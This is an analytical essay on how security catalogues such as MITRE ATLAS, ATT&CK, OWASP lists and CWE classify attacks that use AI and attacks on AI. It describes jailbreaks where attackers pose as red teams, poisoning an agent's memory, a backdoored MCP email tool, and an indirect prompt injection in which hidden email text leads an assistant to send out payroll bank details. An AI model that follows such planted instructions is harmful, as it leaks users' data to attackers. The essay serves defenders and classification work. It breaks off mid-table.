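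Both senses came up in a single conversation at Palo Alto Networks. Hewlett first explained adversarial AI as "AI versus AI", which is narrower than usual because it excludes the spammer who adds a word by hand. When the host asked which adversarial AI attacks concerned him most, he chose "AI versus human attacks" and described a deepfake that persuaded a finance worker to transfer $25 million. The company's glossary page, *What Is Adversarial AI in Machine Learning?*, covers only attacks on AI systems.

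Rapid7, another security company, avoids the problem by using "adversarial AI" for attacks on deployed AI systems and "dark AI" for attackers' use of AI.

The broad usage is understandable and may not be a mistake. In ordinary English, "adversarial AI" could well mean an adversary's AI, much as "enemy aircraft" means the enemy's aircraft. The narrow sense comes from "adversarial machine learning", a phrase that a manager may never have heard.

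### What a buyer would do with one statistic

Suppose a security company announces that "adversarial AI attacks rose by half" among its customers last year, from 200 to 300. The payroll clerk's employer has money for one security project.

If "adversarial AI" means attacks on AI systems, the money should go toward the spam filter, perhaps to check whether outsiders can influence its training data. If it means attacks that use AI, the money is better spent on a second login check and a rule that somebody phones an employee before changing their bank details. Retraining the filter might stop a few phishing emails, but it would do nothing about a cloned voice on the phone.

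If the company added the two kinds of attack together, very different years could have the same total. For simplicity, this table leaves out attacks that belong to both classes.

| | Attacks on AI | Attacks using AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Last year, first possibility | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Last year, second possibility | 120 | 180 | 300 |

In the first possibility, attacks on AI did not rise at all. In the second they rose sixfold, and everything else stood still.

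Real statistics have the same problem. In a survey of security professionals by the security company Deep Instinct, 97% were worried about an incident "due to adversarial AI". The announcement also mentions "AI-powered cyber threats", so the broad sense is likelier, but respondents could have had either in mind. According to BetaNews' *97 percent of organizations worried about AI security threats*, 41% of organisations in the same survey relied on endpoint detection and response (EDR) to protect them from adversarial AI. EDR software watches computers for signs of an intrusion, which makes it a sensible defence against malware written with a chatbot's help but a poor one against false labels in a spam filter's training data. EDR products also often contain machine learning models that attackers can try to fool, which makes the 41% figure even harder to interpret.

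Sophos similarly argues that a hypothetical 300% rise in "AI-related incidents" would be "meaningless" if the figure mixed phishing emails written by GPT with coding agents that install compromised software by accident. Its own taxonomy therefore separates malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of AI. CrowdStrike (2026) likewise reported an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks separately from malicious prompts that attackers injected into AI tools at more than 90 organisations.

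Separating the two categories does not guarantee an accurate count of each, though. Sophos applied its taxonomy to 38 cases and placed 35 under malicious targeting of AI. Its examples of such targeting include a fake Claude website that installed a backdoor on visitors' computers. The criminals used the name of an AI product to deceive people, and no model was involved unless they also used one to build the site. Under the definitions of Schröer and colleagues, this would be neither adversarial AI nor offensive AI. It would be badly wrong to treat the 35 as a count of attacks on models.

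### Jailbreaks belong to both classes

A jailbreak that gets an attacker help with an intrusion is harder to classify, because the attacker deceives the AI and then uses it. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a likely example. An attacker had AI agents read security research, extract attack techniques and test ways to get malware past EDR products. The attacker seems to have told Claude that the project was for a red team, a group that attacks an organisation with its permission to test its defences. Google has also seen attackers pose as students and researchers to get help from AI.

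Schröer and colleagues treat jailbreaking as an adversarial means to offensive ends, so an attacker who uses it this way falls in the overlap between adversarial and offensive AI in their diagram. That is a fair description of the case, but it is not enough for statistics, because a company that adds up the two classes will count the attacker twice.

Logging the jailbreak and the intrusion as successive events works for a phishing email, which the criminal obtains first and sends later. It works less well with an agent, because a single message, such as "This is an authorised test, so scan the following network", can both deceive the model and start the attack.

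A better rule is to record each attack separately and classify it by its victim. The jailbreak is an attack on the model, which its developer can address by closing the account or training the model to rely less on such claims. The scan is an attack on the network, whose owner can patch the exposed machines. Both records can carry the same case number so that anyone counting attackers doesn't count the same one twice.

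*Securing AI Systems* (2025) instead sorts attacks on AI into eleven types, named by mechanism where possible, and lists their impacts separately. It therefore classifies jailbreaks under prompt injection and treats the bypassing of safeguards as an impact. This removes one source of duplicate entries among attacks on AI, but it doesn't help classify the intrusion that follows, because the paper lists only impacts on AI systems.

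Even the adversarial half of the case can be uncertain. A real red team might send the model exactly the same words as the attacker, and the conversation log will not show whether the sender had permission. An analyst who sees only the prompt can say that it might be a jailbreak, but may need the client's contract to determine whether it was authorized.

### The argument for one broad term

A broad category has clear advantages for the many people who discuss AI threats but do not configure filters or patch servers. A board mostly wants to know whether AI has made the company less safe and who is responsible for dealing with it, and one security chief may well be responsible for both kinds of attack. Dixon, writing for leaders in government and business, used a broad definition that suited the article's main warning, that "the real danger of AI lies in how it will enable attackers". A definition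 limited to attacks on models would have excluded that danger. The 2024 survey of offensive AI, which also covers both kinds of attack, lists decision-making and policy development among its purposes.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI, gives a more careful reason for a broad category. Its "Security and Misuse" category covers attacks on models, ordinary weaknesses in the infrastructure around them and the intentional harmful use of AI. All three involve intent, and the taxonomy puts unintentional failures elsewhere because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines". That may be the most useful first distinction for an auditor deciding which specialist to send.

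The same taxonomy then splits the category into AI-specific attacks, system security and harmful misuse. The distinction that Schröer and colleagues want reappears in these subcategories, where defenders have to choose a defence.

The argument for a broad class is sound, but it is not a reason to call that class "adversarial AI". Sophos calls the whole class "AI threats" and, within it, separates attacks that use AI from attacks that target it. A manager who hears "AI threats" knows that the term is broad and can ask what it includes, while "adversarial AI" sounds like a technical term with a settled meaning. Policymakers have more reason than most to avoid the term, because a law that required companies to report "adversarial AI incidents" would leave a bank unsure whether to report every phishing email that a chatbot might have written. A board that wants a single figure can still have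 one if analysts add the separate counts and subtract the cases that appear in both.

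## The case for separate catalogues of attacks on AI

To count attacks on AI separately, analysts need a way to record what the attackers did at each step. MITRE publishes two catalogues for this, ATT&CK for ordinary intrusions and ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain why MITRE wanted both in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. In their view, traditional models of attack "remain essential" but do not fully capture the "unique attack paths introduced by AI".

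A chatbot's memory offers one such path. Many chatbots keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. If an attacker gets an instruction into those notes, perhaps through a document that the chatbot summarises, it can influence every later conversation with that user. An intruder who wants to stay on an ordinary computer usually leaves something behind, such as a program that starts with the machine, and defenders know where to look for it. The instruction in a chatbot's memory is only text, stored where the chatbot normally writes its notes. ATLAS lists this technique as Memory, a sub-technique of AI Agent Context Poisoning.

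### From the 2020 matrix to ATLAS

In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft's announcement, *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), gives two reasons for the project. Microsoft had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine learning systems over the previous four years, and many businesses had not looked closely at the security of their own systems.

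The stated goal of MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) was to "position attacks on ML systems in an ATT&CK-style framework". Until then, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, academic papers, company blogs and conference talks had described these attacks in different vocabularies. The ATT&CK format suited security analysts, who in 2020 had probably never read a paper on evasion but already knew ATT&CK terms such as "initial access".

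NIST's taxonomy classifies individual attacks, while the matrix lays out the stages of a whole operation. An analyst can use the matrix to record that an attacker copied a model, used the copy to prepare a misleading input, and then used that input to get past the original model.

The partners relaunched the matrix in 2021 as ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. An early release contained 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE had taken 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK.

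### How ATLAS works

The July 2026 data release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which refer to a tactic in ATT&CK. MITRE has rewritten the borrowed tactics to suit AI. For example, Defense Evasion covers avoiding "AI-enabled security software", and Lateral Movement mentions model registries and training pipelines as places an intruder might go next.

The two tactics without a counterpart are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. A spammer trying to get past a company's filter needs both. Model access may be as simple as opening an account with the same email provider and seeing which messages arrive. Attack staging is the preparation that follows, such as training a copy of the filter and testing wordings on it until one gets through.

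These stages need their own tactics because the attacker may not have broken into anything yet. In the payroll fraud, gaining access was already a violation because the intruder used a stolen password. Someone attacking a model can be a paying customer who sends it ordinary queries. Access can also be physical, as when someone places a printed pattern in view of a camera. The attacker may do all the staging on their own computer, where defenders can't observe it.

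Techniques and sub-techniques sit below the tactics. Each entry has a description, a number and a tag for the systems it applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "Enterprise", which covers ordinary company systems. An entry also has a reference to ATT&CK where MITRE sees a match.

ATLAS also lists 35 mitigations and 57 case studies, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (August 2026), a guide from the training body EC-Council. MITRE sorts the mitigations into policy, technical measures specific to AI, and those from ordinary cybersecurity. Of the first 23 by number, ten are specific to AI, including adversarial training. Seven are ordinary cybersecurity, such as encrypting files and limiting how many queries a user can send, and six are policy. So attacks on models need their own defences, but a company that follows ATLAS will spend much of its effort on familiar ones.

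Since September 2025, every technique has also had a maturity rating, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident targeting an AI-enabled system. Users can filter the matrix by these ratings, for instance to show only the techniques used in real incidents.

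### The Postmark backdoor, tactic by tactic

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported a backdoor in a software package that let AI agents send email for their users. The package was named after Postmark, a real email service, and used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to agents. It sent each email as requested, but also sent a hidden copy to the attacker.

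MITRE cites Koi's report under two ATLAS entries, one for the compromise of an agent's tools and one for tools with hidden code. The descriptions of other entries fit the remaining steps, so an analyst could record the case like this:

| Tactic | ATLAS entry | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Development | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools | The attacker put the package in a public software registry |
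| Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool | Users installed it and connected it to their agents |
| Execution | User Execution: Poisoned AI Agent Tool | An agent called the tool to send an email |
| Persistence | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation | Installed copies could keep working after the registry removed the package |
| Defense Evasion | Masquerading | The package had a trusted name and did its advertised job |
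| Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The tool sent hidden copies to the attacker |
| Impact | External Harms: User Harm | A stranger received private email |

The table gives a defender several places to intervene. A company could restrict which tools its agents may use, check packages before installing them or look for unexpected recipients in its outgoing mail.

The case supports MITRE's argument less than it first appears to, because the attack didn't involve fooling a model. MITRE notes that this kind of tool poisoning "does not require the model to interpret or follow malicious instructions". The same hidden code in an ordinary mail program would have copied a person's emails just as well. Neither of the two tactics unique to ATLAS appears in the table. AI did change the setting, since an agent can send many emails without a person looking at each one, and the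 attacker reached it through a kind of software that barely existed a few years earlier.

ATLAS is therefore wider than adversarial AI in the narrow sense. NIST would leave the Postmark backdoor and the credential-stealing program in LiteLLM to a traditional taxonomy, but ATLAS can classify both. The LiteLLM case fits "AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software", which covers the packages that developers use to build AI systems.

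MITRE does at least give analysts a rule for telling these cases apart, which a catalogue needs if two analysts are to file the same case in the same place. A tool counts as poisoned if its description, code or responses make it behave differently from its stated function. If a package only delivers conventional malware and does not change how the tool works, MITRE suggests calling it a malicious package. If a tool that works as stated fetches a document containing a planted instruction, the case belongs under a third entry, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning.

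### How much of ATLAS is specific to AI

References to ATT&CK give a rough measure of how much the two catalogues share. The July 2026 release has 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. Of these 178 entries, 37 refer to ATT&CK (28 techniques and 9 sub-techniques).

The figure of 141 overstates what is new. Sixteen of those entries have only the "Enterprise" tag, and several of the sixteen describe ordinary hacking, such as Reverse Shell, in which a compromised computer opens a connection back to the attacker. Excluding all sixteen leaves 125 entries, about 70% of the total.

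| | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to ATT&CK | 18 | 17 | 2 | 37 |
| No reference, "Enterprise" tag only | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| No reference, tagged for AI systems | 43 | 68 | 14 | 125 |
| **All entries** | **68** | **92** | **18** | **178** |

Even 125 is probably too high. It includes User Execution, which shares its name with an ATT&CK entry, and Financial Harm, which is not specific to AI. But the count also leaves out some entries that refer to ATT&CK and are still mostly about AI. AI Service Proxies, for example, covers businesses that resell access to AI models, but it refers to ATT&CK's entry on renting serverless computing. The count also predates version 20 of ATT&CK, in which MITRE added AI-focused techniques in October 2026. Still, no reasonable correction would make most of ATLAS a copy of ATT&CK, so Cunningham and Dotter are right that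 there is a good deal to record.

The table also shows less evidence for the entries most original to ATLAS. MITRE rates about a third of the entries in the third row as realized, compared with about half of those that refer to ATT&CK.

A few ATLAS entries cover offensive AI rather than attacks on AI. Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS as a knowledge base of techniques "targeting AI-enabled systems", but it includes Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, in which a criminal might call a payroll clerk in her manager's cloned voice, even if her employer has no AI. Another entry, Generate Malicious Commands, cites the LameHug malware, which used a language model against ordinary government computers. Anyone who counts every ATLAS entry in a year's threat reports as an attack on AI will therefore mix two categories that separate definitions were meant to distinguish.

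### Agents and the move to monthly releases

ATLAS's coverage of agents has grown fastest. Of its 178 entries, 65 were created on or after September 30, 2025, including 33 in the first seven months of 2026. Twenty-seven entries apply only to agents, and 26 of them are among those 65. The exception, AI Agent Tool Invocation, dates from 2023, when MITRE called it LLM Plugin Compromise.

The first large batch came in September 2025, when MITRE and Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, added 15 techniques and sub-techniques. These include ways to tamper with an agent's memory, read passwords from its settings and make its tools send data to an outsider.

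Much of the rest came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Its participants include Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Siemens and Verizon Business. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the phase that ended with the April 2026 updates helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also built the maturity filter and began writing attack scripts, starting with prompt injection against a company chatbot, so that defenders can rehearse.

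During the same phase, ATLAS moved to monthly releases, and the team produced its first "rapid response" report, a format for analysing an AI security incident soon after it happens. In February 2026, the centre published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (2026) summarises the investigation, which matched patterns in incidents around the agent to ATLAS techniques.

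Neither ATT&CK nor NIST's taxonomy changes as fast as ATLAS, which had a detailed list of attacks on agents by early 2026.

The speed of these updates has made the catalogue less accurate. An entry from June 2026 describes how attackers use stolen web session cookies, small files that keep a user logged in, to reach chat histories and the control panels of agents. Its only tag is "Predictive AI", so a team that filters for attacks on agents will miss it. A link in its description that should lead to the technique for stealing the cookies has the ID number for Deploy AI Agent instead. These mistakes are easy to fix, and MITRE's monthly schedule lets it correct them soon, but until then a company that loads the data automatically will load the errors too.

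### OWASP's lists of risks

OWASP, a non-profit best known for ranking the main security risks in web applications, also publishes lists that, like ATLAS, are specific to AI. The 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* ranks prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second, followed by supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency, leaks of the system prompt, weaknesses in the databases that supply a model with documents, misinformation and unbounded consumption. OWASP's list for agents, published in December 2025, begins with the hijacking of an agent's goal and the misuse of its tools and ends with rogue agents.

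OWASP writes these lists for developers deciding what to fix first. Inside Job's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a short guide to the catalogue, describes the first list as concerned with "application-layer risks". The items are of different kinds. Prompt injection is a technique, excessive agency is a design flaw where the developer gives a model more power than its job requires, and sensitive information disclosure is an outcome. Misinformation doesn't need an attacker. Mixing them would be a serious fault in a catalogue of attacker behaviour, but it matters less in a checklist for a design review.

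An example shows the difference. Suppose the payroll company gives its clerk an email assistant, an agent that can read her mail, search the salary files and send messages. An attacker sends her an email with white text on a white background, instructing the assistant to find the employees' bank details and send them to an outside address. When the clerk asks for a summary of her morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text and follows the instructions.

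| Step | ATLAS | OWASP, language model applications | OWASP, agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes and hides the instruction | LLM Prompt Crafting; LLM Prompt Obfuscation | None | None |
| The email arrives | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | None | None |
| The assistant follows the instruction | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
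| It searches the salary files | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Excessive Agency | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| It sends the bank details out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |

A developer may well get more from the OWASP columns. "Excessive agency" points to a fix: the assistant could be allowed to summarise mail but not send it, or it could ask the clerk before sending anything outside the company. An analyst investigating the theft needs the ATLAS column, which lists the events in order, including the attacker's preparation. That order suggests a detection rule, such as an alert when an agent emails an unfamiliar address soon after reading a message from outside.

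Two of ATLAS's sub-techniques of prompt injection seem to fit this example. Indirect describes the route by which the instruction arrived. Triggered is for instructions that take effect after a user's action or some other event, which here is the clerk's request for a summary. MITRE's definitions include no rule for choosing between the two, although an analyst could reasonably record both.

### One intrusion in two catalogues

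A separate catalogue can split the record of a single intrusion. Suppose an attacker phishes a payroll clerk's password, logs in as her and plants an instruction in her AI assistant's memory. An analyst might file the phishing and the login in ATT&CK and the planted instruction in ATLAS. To somebody who later searches only ATT&CK, the intrusion will appear to have stopped at the login, and a search of only ATLAS won't show how the attacker reached the assistant.

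ATLAS partly avoids this by including its own versions of common ATT&CK techniques, such as phishing and the use of valid accounts, so the analyst could record the whole intrusion there. A program could then use the entries' references to ATT&CK to copy the phishing and the login into the company's ATT&CK statistics. The planted instruction would still have no counterpart in ATT&CK, but it would be part of one complete record.

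This only works if somebody maintains the references, and MITRE hasn't always done so. ATLAS has separate entries for exploiting software to steal credentials and exploiting it to evade defences, but both refer to the same ATT&CK technique, T1211, so at least one reference is probably wrong. The tactics no longer match either, because the July release of ATLAS still had Defense Evasion as a single tactic three months after ATT&CK split it in two. An analyst who moves a case from ATLAS to ATT&CK therefore has to decide by hand which of the two new tactics applies.

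Such faults are an argument for better maintenance, and the same organisation maintains both catalogues. Merging ATLAS and ATT&CK would remove the need for a crosswalk, but it would also force them onto one release schedule and one standard of evidence. Companies that have built hundreds of detection rules on ATT&CK have good reason not to want it to change every month, but two releases a year may be too few for a company that has just given agents access to its email.

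### Entries that rest on demonstrations

One objection to ATLAS is that it accepts weaker evidence than ATT&CK. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", whereas ATLAS also includes techniques that only researchers and red teams have used. By MITRE's ratings, 110 of the 178 ATLAS entries, or 62%, have not appeared in a real incident. Red teams tend to publish clever or new attacks, while criminals mostly prefer cheap and reliable ones. A company that tried to defend against everything in ATLAS could therefore spend a lot of money on attacks that real attackers don't use.

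MITRE has good reason not to limit ATLAS to observed attacks, because real attacks on models can leave very little evidence. An attacker who has a copy of a model can prepare and test an attack offline, and the victim may see only one odd input. Many companies probably don't keep a full record of what their chatbots read. If ATLAS included only observed attacks, its coverage of attack staging would be thin, more because defenders seldom see that stage than because attackers seldom carry it out.

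The maturity ratings are a sensible compromise if users can trust them, but two of them are hard to justify under the same definition. MITRE gives Deepfake-Assisted Phishing the lowest rating, feasible, although the entry cites a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The reason may be that a realized technique must have been used against an AI-enabled system, whereas this fraud targeted Arup's staff. But that requirement would also rule out MITRE's realized rating for Generate Malicious Commands, because the only campaign cited there, LameHug, was not aimed at AI systems.

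A technique also needs only one incident to be rated "realized", so the rating doesn't show how common the technique is. A company that hid everything below that level would hide Indirect prompt injection, the technique used to get the payroll company's bank details, because MITRE rates it as "demonstrated". It would also hide 19 of the 27 entries that apply only to agents. The ratings are more useful for deciding what to work on first than for deciding what to ignore, especially for a company whose agents read email from strangers.

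## The case for extending general security catalogues

An intruder who uses AI still has to get into a network, find passwords and reach the machine that holds the data. ATT&CK already has entries for those steps, which is the main reason to add AI to the general catalogues instead of creating a separate one. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which attackers used AI agents to automate intrusions, and found that the agents used standard tools. Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary, whose talk at MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* had "the Illusion of Change" in its title, argues that intruders' methods change less than the industry claims.

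Defenders have also put years of work into ATT&CK, so a new entry there reaches a bank's security team through software the team already runs, while a new catalogue has to win its users one by one. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) upgraded a set of tools that show what has changed between versions of ATT&CK, with partners including Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Lloyds Banking Group.

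Many of these teams are still far from covering ATT&CK as it stands. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* cites a finding by another vendor, CardinalOps, that companies' alerting systems miss roughly 79% of the ATT&CK techniques that real attackers use. Both vendors sell products to companies with this problem, so the figure may be too high. But if it is roughly right, most companies would gain more from writing alerting rules for techniques already in ATT&CK than from studying a second catalogue.

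### One record of the payroll fraud

Suppose the criminal in the payroll fraud uses a chatbot to prepare. An analyst could record the whole case in ATT&CK:

| What the criminal does | ATT&CK entry | Entry if the criminal used no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an account with a chatbot | Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence | None |
| Asks it who works in payroll | Query Public AI Services | Search Open Websites/Domains |
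| Has it write the email | Generate Content: Written Content | The same |
| Sends the email to the clerk | Phishing | The same |
| Logs in as the clerk | Valid Accounts | The same |
| Changes the bank details | Financial Theft | The same |

AI makes no difference to the steps in the last four rows, which the employer has the best chance of stopping. If the first three rows were in a separate catalogue, neither catalogue's record would connect the chatbot's email to the forty missing salaries.

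MITRE already keeps combined records of this kind in ATT&CK. One covers a campaign of destructive attacks in Poland in 2025, which D3 Security describes as the first use of data-wiping malware against a NATO member's energy infrastructure. The record lists a program called LazyWiper, which MITRE says is believed to have been written by a language model because the code contains nonsensical comments. That evidence is fairly weak, and if an analyst later rejected it, only one line of the record would need correcting. If an AI catalogue had included the attack because of those comments, the whole case might have to move to another catalogue.

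### Observed behaviour as the entry requirement

ATT&CK records what attackers have done. *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Just Dropped*, a post by the security vendor SCYTHE, states without qualification that MITRE adds techniques based on observed operations, not speculation.

Strom and colleagues, who set out the design of ATT&CK, describe looser criteria. They distinguish techniques publicly reported in real use from those MITRE knows about only through private reports. They also allow for techniques that attackers probably use but nobody reports, and for published research with no sign of real use. MITRE has discretion to admit even these, depending on how useful the technique would be to attackers and how likely they are to adopt it. It admitted Hardware Additions, which covers devices that an intruder plugs into a computer or network, although public reports of real attackers using such devices are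 scarce. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, use them often.

ATT&CK normally adds a technique only after someone reports a real attacker using it, so an attack that has worked only in a laboratory will usually be left out. ATLAS can include such attacks. If a researcher showed that membership inference can reveal which patients' records a hospital's model was trained on, MITRE could list the method in ATLAS straight away and rate it "feasible".

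Defenders benefit when MITRE waits for a technique to appear in a real incident before adding it to ATT&CK. Companies often measure what share of ATT&CK techniques they can detect. If MITRE added the 110 ATLAS entries that have not appeared in a real incident, this share would immediately fall at nearly every company, and security teams would be under pressure to raise it.

The rule works badly for attacks that leave victims little evidence, such as copying a model, unless MITRE uses its discretion to admit them.

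### How AI entered ATT&CK

AI first got its own entry in MITRE ATT&CK in April 2024, when version 15 added the sub-technique Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007). About ten weeks earlier, Microsoft had reported that state-backed hackers were using language models. The sub-technique covers getting access to generative AI tools, which MITRE lists alongside malware, exploits and certificates as things an attacker might acquire before an intrusion.

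Version 19, released on April 28, 2026, added two techniques for what attackers do with such tools. Query Public AI Services (T1682) covers asking a chatbot about possible targets. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) cites Kimsuky, a North Korean group that used language models to find think tanks and experts to phish. Generate Content (T1683) has one sub-technique for written material and one for audio, images and video. MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026) says attackers may produce such content themselves, get it from third parties or make it with AI.

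MITRE wrote the entries to have little overlap. Getting access to a chatbot belongs under Artificial Intelligence, using it to research a target under Query Public AI Services, and using it to write an email under Generate Content. Malicious code belongs under an older technique, Develop Capabilities, rather than under Generate Content.

Some of MITRE's examples don't fit these definitions well. The Artificial Intelligence entry is about preparation, but one of its examples is LameHug, the malware that queries a language model for commands after it has got into the victim's computer. MITRE lists the GTG-1002 campaign under Generate Content because Claude Code wrote up each phase of the attack, including the credentials it had collected. That definition allows for content made during an operation, but it mostly covers material for deceiving people, and these notes were presumably for the attackers.

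D3 Security describes the approach in version 19 as "tracking the behavior, not the tool", and Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) makes the same point. Generate Content fits that description because it applies equally to an email that the criminal wrote by hand, but Query Public AI Services does not. A criminal who looks up the payroll clerk with a search engine wants the same information, for the same purpose, as one who asks a chatbot, yet ATT&CK puts the two actions under different entries because the tools differ.

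Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK, released on October 13, 2026, added attacks on AI. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* (Rees), a study aid, lists Indirect Prompt Injection as T1698 and Direct Prompt Injection as T1699. A Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), says the new version also covers data exfiltration through AI agents.

| Entry | Added | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
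| Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | April 2024 | With AI |
| Query Public AI Services (T1682) | April 2026 | With AI |
| Generate Content (T1683) | April 2026 | With AI or without it |
| Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | October 2026 | On AI |
| Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) | October 2026 | On AI |
| Taking data out through AI agents | October 2026 | Probably on AI, if the agent belongs to the victim |

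Both prompt injection techniques are listed under Execution, the tactic of running malicious code. This classification treats text that a model reads as a kind of program, which is reasonable for an agent. Greshake and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 paper. The security vendor PolicyLayer summarizes it as saying that a model that processes prompts from retrieved documents in effect lets strangers run code with its tools.

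ATLAS covers the same attacks with a single technique, LLM Prompt Injection, and lists the indirect form as sub-technique AML.T0051.001 (MITRE, *Indirect*). A crosswalk therefore has to match an ATLAS sub-technique to an ATT&CK technique. A company that counts only techniques will get one from ATLAS and two from ATT&CK.

### What defenders can do with the entries

The entries for attacks that use AI give the victim very little to act on. MITRE says all three activities are hard to prevent because they happen outside the company's defences. The employer in the payroll fraud cannot see a criminal's conversation with a chatbot. MITRE advises looking for related stages of the attack instead, such as the phishing email or the first break-in.

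These entries are still useful to people who study attackers. An analyst can search ATT&CK for groups that use AI and compare them, and *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps a year of AI-assisted attacks to the catalogue. But the detection advice supports the case for a general catalogue better than the entries do. If the best way to catch an attacker who uses AI is to watch for phishing and strange logins, then ATT&CK already had the entries that matter most.

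Prompt injection is different because it happens inside the victim's own systems. A company can log what its email assistant reads and what it does next, and remove permissions the assistant doesn't need. An ATT&CK entry may well lead a security team to do this for the first time.

### AI's share of the catalogue

ATT&CK's main matrix, which covers ordinary company networks, had 222 techniques in version 19 and has 227 in version 20. In version 19, the two that most clearly concerned AI were Query Public AI Services and Generate Content, and neither is an attack on AI. The two kinds of prompt injection and the entry on agents bring the number of AI-related techniques in version 20 to about five, or 2% of the total. This count excludes sub-techniques, such as the one named Artificial Intelligence.

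The figure is a rough minimum. Other entries mention AI in passing, such as Social Engineering, which was added in version 19 and includes "AI-enabled voice interactions". Version 20 also adds the technique Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), and the automation could include AI.

The importance of the 2% figure depends on the kind of attack. It is a poor measure of how well a catalogue covers attackers who use AI, because the other 98% of techniques apply to them too. For example, a stolen password works the same way whether a person or an AI agent enters it.

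Version 20 of ATT&CK has limited coverage of attacks on AI. It covers only a few of the 125 ATLAS entries that are tagged for AI systems and have no reference to ATT&CK. For instance, an analyst can now record an instruction planted in a chatbot's memory as prompt injection, but none of the 22 techniques that Rees lists under Persistence is specific to chatbot memory.

MITRE could close most of this gap by copying the 125 entries into the main matrix. The matrix has 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so it would grow by about 18%, whereas version 20 increased the total by nine. Companies would have to review far more entries at once than they are used to, and many companies don't run the systems that the new entries describe.

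### Weakness lists

MITRE has taken the same approach with CWE, its list of software and hardware flaws, by adding AI entries to the general list. The oldest, CWE-1039, dates from 2018. It covers products that use machine learning or a similar mechanism to recognise things but don't properly handle inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong answer. A spam filter has this weakness if adding the word "meeting" to a spam email gets it through.

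Two CWE entries from 2024 concern generative AI. CWE-1426, added in July, covers products that don't adequately check a model's output before using it. CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", was added in November and applies to products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the developer's instructions from outside text. A later entry, CWE-1434, covers unsafe settings for how a model generates its output.

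All four describe weaknesses that an attack on AI could exploit. CWE does not need a matching set for attacks that use AI, because a weakness belongs to the product, not the attacker. A payroll system that accepts a password with no second check has CWE-308, "Use of Single-factor Authentication", whether a person or an AI wrote the phishing email that stole the password. A weakness list is simpler in this respect than ATT&CK, where MITRE has to decide each time whether the attacker's use of AI deserves an entry.

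Putting prompt injection in a general catalogue also shows what it has in common with older flaws. CWE places it in the same family as command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command. Developers have known about command injection for decades, so the comparison is a quick way to explain prompt injection.

Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection can mislead developers about the remedy. A programmer can usually stop an attacker from slipping commands into a database query by sending the command and the data separately. A language model processes instructions and data as one stream of text, and no method of marking the boundary between them works every time. A developer who reads the term "improper neutralization" may assume that proper neutralisation is available and give an email assistant more power than is safe.

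CAPEC, a related MITRE list, describes attack patterns and links them to weaknesses in CWE. Version 3.9, published in January 2023, has no pattern specifically for adversarial inputs or prompt injection. The closest patterns are general ones, such as Input Data Manipulation and Command Injection. A developer who starts from CWE-1427 and wants to know how the attack unfolds will get more help from ATLAS.

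### How late ATT&CK was with prompt injection

One objection to MITRE's rule is that a catalogue of observed attacks will always be late, because somebody has to suffer an attack before it can be listed. Prompt injection is a good test of this objection because its early dates are well known. The security company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022. That September, the engineer Riley Goodside published examples of it and the programmer Simon Willison named it. The paper by Greshake and colleagues followed in February 2023, and *Indirect Prompt Injection* (Aizen, 2025) cites it for the indirect form.

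| Catalogue | Date of its first entry for prompt injection | Time since September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's list for language model applications | August 2023 | 11 months |
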